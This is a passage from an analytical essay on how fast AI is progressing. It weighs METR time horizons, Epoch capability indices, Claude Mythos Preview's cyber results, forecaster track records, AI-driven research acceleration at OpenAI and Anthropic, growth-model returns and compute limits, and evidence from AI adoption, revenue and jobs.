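Equal steps on METR's graph also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

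A single impressive model is even harder to interpret. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend since 2023 predicted about 7.5 hours, which is inside that interval, so the result was a reason to expect faster progress but did not prove a jump.

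METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress is also becoming harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the graph also misleads people about real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using the graph to predict when AI will replace researchers, but a weaker one to using it to look for jumps, because a measure can be much too high and still rise smoothly.

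### Epoch AI's index and the problem of scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The writer Benjamin Todd thinks progress has continued at the faster rate since then (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

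Another change may have come in 2026. METR graphed a version of the index for Anthropic's models, and dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to see whether Claude Mythos, a larger and more powerful family of models, was a single jump or the start of a steeper line. METR argued against a jump alone. The points also fit a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. But with so few models, a curve that can both jump and change slope will fit almost anything, so the graph is only a reason to watch the next few models closely.

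A deeper problem with all such graphs is that nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same improvement in AI, the way one degree Celsius means the same amount of heating at any everyday temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that people therefore can't say whether a model was a big leap or a small step. Benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but Lewis points out that a small rise in score might be a giant leap in ability, or the reverse. For example, going from never making scientific breakthroughs to occasionally making them matters far more than going from occasionally to often.

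Lewis is right about units, but forecasters can partly avoid the problem by measuring in time. If one model leads, they can count how many months the others take to match it, which requires only a ranking. The method works less well for a new model, because forecasters have to extend the earlier trend, and the shape of that trend depends on the scale they chose.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

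Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them, and gave it only to selected organizations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tests the claim with an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

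The interval excludes zero, and seven months is a lot in a field that changes this quickly, but it is far less than the jumps of ten years or more that AI Impacts looked for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* similarly describes the model as a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. On curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The apparent jump also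 depends on which flaws people count. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that records of flaws that attackers exploit had grown much more slowly than records of known flaws.

Commentators used Claude Mythos to argue both that AI progress is smooth and that it is sudden. foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, saw a dangerous threshold effect. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model was roughly on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but agreed that it had crossed a threshold in how dangerous AI was to computer security. These views are compatible. An attack that almost works is harmless, so a model can become dangerous quite suddenly after improving for years.

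### Who forecast the last 18 months best

In an October 2026 article, Todd scored forecasts about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
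| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
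| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests in the table, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027. This was partly because finding a new idea seemed much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

Most of these mistakes can be explained without a sudden jump. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Extending the newer trend would have produced better forecasts. The forecasts about famous mathematics problems were different, because there were hardly any earlier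 successes to extrapolate from.

Forecasters also did well on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

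Extending trends too aggressively led to the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was still closer than most forecasts.

The ranking is weak evidence of skill because the most optimistic group will look best in a period of unusually fast progress, whatever the reasons for its optimism. Todd also grouped people by their work or forecasting record rather than by home discipline, so the results can't show whether computer scientists did better than economists or physicists.

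### Thresholds or trend lines?

Trend lines have done better at predicting broad measures of ability. METR's task lengths and Epoch AI's index have risen fairly steadily, though their slopes have changed, and no model has been years ahead of the others. If AI progress resembled a nuclear chain reaction or the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans, some model might by now have risen far above these trends, but none has. People who expect a threshold can reply that AI hasn't reached it yet, and the record doesn't rule that out.

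Threshold framings have been a better guide to what people can suddenly do with AI. Most AI researchers didn't expect it to solve famous mathematics problems for decades, and they couldn't have worked out when it would from an accurate forecast of average test scores. Smooth growth in the underlying ability makes little difference to someone whose software is under attack or whose life's work was an open problem.

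The distinction matters most for work that AI can't yet do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a job that takes judgment and has no answer to check. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But a score of zero on an all-or-nothing test doesn't show how close a model is to passing it. In the worked example, the model solved none of the hundred long problems at the start and 37 of them a year later. Grading the designs for partial success and repeating the test with each new model would give researchers a much better idea of how close models are to doing this work.

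## Does AI speed up its own research, and does the economy follow?

Designing evaluations is one small part of AI research, and companies have begun to measure how well their models do the rest. These measurements bear on two disputes about takeoff: whether AI speeds up its own research enough to overcome diminishing returns, and whether the wider economy speeds up as well. The answers could differ, since an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while GDP barely changed, and robots could greatly raise GDP over decades without an intelligence explosion.

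### Research tasks that agents finish alone

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates how often coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

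The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. If agents were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, reducing it from 46% to 21%. The actual rate for the longer tasks was 35%. Agents can apparently do some kinds of work even when it takes all day, but fail quickly at others.

Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates don't describe AI research as a whole. They may understate how much agents have improved, because people give better agents harder work. But they also leave out work that nobody delegates. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. In the months up to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

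Researchers clearly find the agents useful. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report the figure was $2,400. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spend about $23,000 a day. But spending is an input to research, so it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If agents did 46% of all research work without taking up anyone's time, and the other 54% took as long as before, research would go less than twice as fast, by Amdahl's law.

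For now, these figures fit the economists' weak-links argument well. Work that agents do badly will take up more and more of researchers' time. That reading would have to change if agents caught up in their weakest categories within a year or two, particularly if they also began to choose which experiments were worth running.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Staff from METR, which measures AI time horizons, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine the pace of its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

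The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

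METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the next year.

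Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are broadly consistent with this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

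In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. An experiment would provide better evidence, but METR (2026) has had trouble running one because many software developers now refuse to do some tasks without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to take part, the experiment will underestimate the benefit.

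There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, which counts against the view that the feedback is negligible. The same findings are much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. If agents took over half of all research tasks and then stopped improving, research would speed up once and stay at the new speed. If each improvement let them take over more tasks, the pace would keep rising. These two scenarios would have looked much the same in October 2026. A second doubling of the pace, with staff and computing power growing no faster than before, would favor an explosion, while a return to the old trend would suggest a one-time gain.

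### How researchers estimate the returns

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had usually assumed. The source of progress matters here because faster software research would make little difference if most progress came from building bigger computers.

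An explosion depends on how much algorithmic progress a given amount of research produces. 80,000 Hours asks in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* whether doubling the research effort, with the same chips, would at least double the quality of the algorithms.

To estimate this return, researchers divide the number of times efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times research effort doubled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, or 2.6 doublings. If research effort quadruples in the same year, or doubles twice, the return is 1.3 and progress can sustain itself. 80,000 Hours uses a slower rate, a little over threefold a year, for growth in the number of AI models a chip can run. At exactly threefold, with the same growth in research effort, the return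 is 0.8 and progress fades unless people keep adding resources. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but the example shows that an ordinary disagreement about data can reverse the forecast.

The published estimates are close to the dividing line. Forethought estimated 1.2, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) estimated 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. These estimates rely on data from a period when people did most of the research, so they assume that AI researchers will face about the same returns.

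### More AI researchers or better ones

Tadepalli objects to a common simplification in these models, that enough weak researchers are equal to one excellent researcher. Under this assumption, some number of first-year students could replace the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, meaning how much AI labor a chip supplies, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

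To see why the difference matters, suppose a company has 100 human researchers and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, as in the economists' examples. Tadepalli's formula then gives the following research output, where one person working without AI produces 1:

| AI labor available | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to 1,000 people | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
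| Equal to 10,000 people | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| Equal to 100,000 people | 400 | 9,251 | 92,584 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundred times more AI labor raises output by 10%, because people can't keep up with the other half. If AI labor stays equal to 1,000 people, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same labor has to cover more work. Output rises enormously only when both the amount of AI labor and the share of tasks it can do increase.

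An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is probably the limiting factor. If x in the growth equation is the total research done so far, adjusted for duplicated work, the returns exponent p eventually equals the smaller of the two returns. At the efficiency estimate of 1.07, each doubling of that total takes 5% less time than the last. At the low end of the efficiency interval, each doubling takes 46% more time than the last, and at the high end it takes 65% less.

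Tadepalli ran many simulations with values drawn from the uncertain range of each input, and 49% of them ended in an explosion. Forethought had given a self-sustaining software loop a 50% chance, but the two figures draw on much of the same research, so they are not independent. Tadepalli's simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency progress is the input to measure next. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth, and existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

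In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even if people always do some of the research. As AI improves, it takes over the remaining tasks faster, so the human share can shrink quickly enough that it doesn't prevent an explosion. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which leads to steady growth.

Tadepalli's capability estimate depends on a questionable assumption. It is based on METR's time horizons and on how long tasks take people, so it assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do are mainly the long ones. OpenAI's figures suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much. If people still have to do a few short tasks that agents are bad at, capability could become the limit after all.

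### Runaway growth without a singularity

In Tadepalli's model, any self-sustaining acceleration reaches infinity in finite time. Ord showed in August that this result comes from the mathematical form of such models, in which growth depends on a power of the quantity that is growing.

Ord starts from a more general equation, dx/dt = f(x), where growth can depend on the current level of x in any way. The time x takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(x), which adds up the time taken by each small gain. A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. If f(x) = x² and x starts at 1, the total is 1. If f(x) = x·log x and x starts above 1, the total is infinite, even though growth accelerates forever. In that case, x would take the same amount of time to go from 100 to 10,000, from 10,000 to 100 million, and from 100 million to 10^16.

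Nobody could tell such a curve from one with a singularity with only a year or two of data. The difference matters less for safety than it might seem, because either curve would leave human researchers far behind. So forecasters shouldn't treat evidence against a singularity as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

Ord also points out that many recent models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor, with no increase in its intelligence. These models may underestimate what is possible, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

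### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out what they need for experiments, which is a large omission. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have contributed more to recent progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

OpenAI's response to a security problem in the summer provides some evidence that it wasn't short of research ideas. In August, tighter restrictions on its Astra models cut the computing power used for reinforcement learning with them by 59.2% in a week. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. If they had been short of ideas, more of those chips would have sat idle. But OpenAI didn't report whether the replacement experiments were as valuable, and researchers may have been right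 to put some of them off.

How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With fixed compute, twice as much labor makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and ten times as much makes it 3.5 times as fast. Returns to labor diminish, but the pace has no ceiling. If labor and compute were instead hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labor could at most double the pace.

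Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for these extra chips cuts AI's share to less than half. For example, doubling both labor and compute doubles progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%.

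But the two inputs also make each other more useful. More compute alone would raise progress by 37%, so without the extra AI labor the company would lose 63 points of the 100-point gain. Either 46% or 63% is a fair measure of the AI labor's contribution, depending on the question. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this either, because a company can run many more experiments while training models of the same size.

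The evidence on compute favors a slower takeoff than the software models alone suggest, because chips take longer to make than programs. That conclusion would be weaker if researchers learned to get reliable results from much smaller experiments. Companies could help outsiders judge whether it holds by publishing how they divide their compute, one of the measurements Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

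### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. At the time, the member who expected the fastest progress gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

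In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence is that AI itself has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. This matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They note that this is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, the same speedup would take 2.6 times as much labor if compute were unchanged. Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

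They checked the new date in several ways:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
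| Use their full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would affect them together. If the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4, as METR found when it included all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's effect is only a factor of about 1.3. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and the measurement is this uncertain, measurement error probably explains part of the mismatch.

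Extrapolation also gives very different results from the judgment of the people involved. In METR's survey, the gain in the value of people's work from AI rose from 30% to 100% in a year. If that gain grew by the same factor again, AI would multiply the value of their work by 4.3 in March 2027, but respondents expected it to multiply that value by only 2.5.

AI 2027 has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that at 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group now estimates that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks shorter timelines are justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems a reasonable response to one important but heavily redacted report. The group's forecast favors the computer scientists'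 feedback loop and is an unusually clear test of it, because anyone will be able to see by 2028 whether AI companies still need human researchers.

### How quickly people have taken up AI

80,000 Hours divides people who expect AI to transform the world into two camps. Those who expect a fast takeoff emphasize software and typically come from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science. Those who expect change over 5 to 20 years emphasize chips and robots and typically come from economics. This division is based on an impression rather than a survey, but it explains why the two camps look for evidence in different places. The first camp gives the most weight to test scores and research speed. The second camp's forecast also depends on whether people outside the AI companies buy AI and put it to work.

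People have adopted AI very quickly. OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Electric lighting and home computers took decades to reach half of households. The first figure counts users and the others count households, but no plausible adjustment for that difference would make AI's spread look slow.

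AI was easier to start using than electricity or the home computer. Electricity companies had to run wires to each house, and families had to pay a lot for their first computer. Most people who try a chatbot already have a phone or computer and an internet connection, and they can often use it free. User numbers are therefore a poor test of the dynamo analogy, in which the slow part came after factory owners had bought their motors. A law firm whose staff all use a chatbot may still organize cases, training and fees as it did in 2022.

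The number of users is also growing more slowly. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, but OpenAI's total a year later was only about 50% higher. Revenue growth has sped up, evidently because customers are paying for much heavier use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

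Much of this apparent runaway growth comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts at $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated (each has p = 1 in the growth equation). Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it is the larger company. If it can, the industry will have accelerated.

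Revenue matters for takeoff even without an acceleration, because companies spend it on chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading companies have been increasing their computing power three- or fourfold a year and their revenue four- or fivefold. As long as revenue grows faster than computing power, each round of investment can pay for a larger one. These growth rates are good evidence for the chip feedback loop, but a year or two in which companies added chips and revenue failed to keep up would count strongly against it.

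### Output and jobs

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue was about $100 billion in July 2026, or about a third of 1% of US GDP. That share overstates their direct contribution to GDP, because some customers live abroad, and when a business buys AI to make something else, only the final product counts towards GDP. Revenue can also understate how much AI benefits people. Todd points out that competition from open models keeps prices below what AI is worth to customers, and free use adds almost nothing to GDP however much people value it.

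Time savings are similar. If a chatbot helps an accountant finish an hour early and she goes home, she is better off but output is the same. Output rises if she takes on another client, but a client has to find her first, and a manager may have to change how the office assigns work.

Even if AI were already raising productivity modestly, the effect would be hard to see in national figures. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic's highest estimate of AI's contribution, 1.8 points a year, would stand out after about two years. Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points would take about eight years, and Acemoglu's 0.06 points more than a thousand. A year or two of disappointing growth therefore can't show which of the economists who expect gradual change is right. Explosive growth would be obvious without statistical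 tests, because at 30% a year the economy would double in under three years.

Nothing like that has happened. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026 and employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The country has about 160 million jobs, so that change is well within the survey's margin of error. But hiring has stalled. If output keeps growing while employment and hours don't, measured productivity must rise, as expected in Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase." Lower immigration can also slow hiring, though, so flat employment alone isn't evidence that AI is replacing people.

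Companies have blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would predict. So far, building AI may have created more jobs than companies say AI has eliminated, although many companies that hire fewer people because of AI never announce it.

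Any effect of AI on employment would probably show first among young workers, who do much of the routine work that AI does well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear drop in the total number of workers. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026), which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

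These results can all be true. If people aged 22 to 25 were 7% of the workforce and a fifth of them had highly exposed jobs, a 19% fall in those jobs would reduce total employment by less than 0.3%. Young programmers could therefore have great trouble finding work even if the economy looked healthy overall.

The jobs and output data support the economists who expect slow diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor would also have predicted, but they are poor evidence about AI research itself. The economists' forecast would be hard to defend if US output grew by more than 5% a year for several years when the country wasn't recovering from a recession, or if companies in ordinary industries began to replace whole departments within a year or two of getting a new model. If AI companies automated nearly all their own research and growth was still near 2% ten years later, the people who expect an explosion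 would have to explain why.
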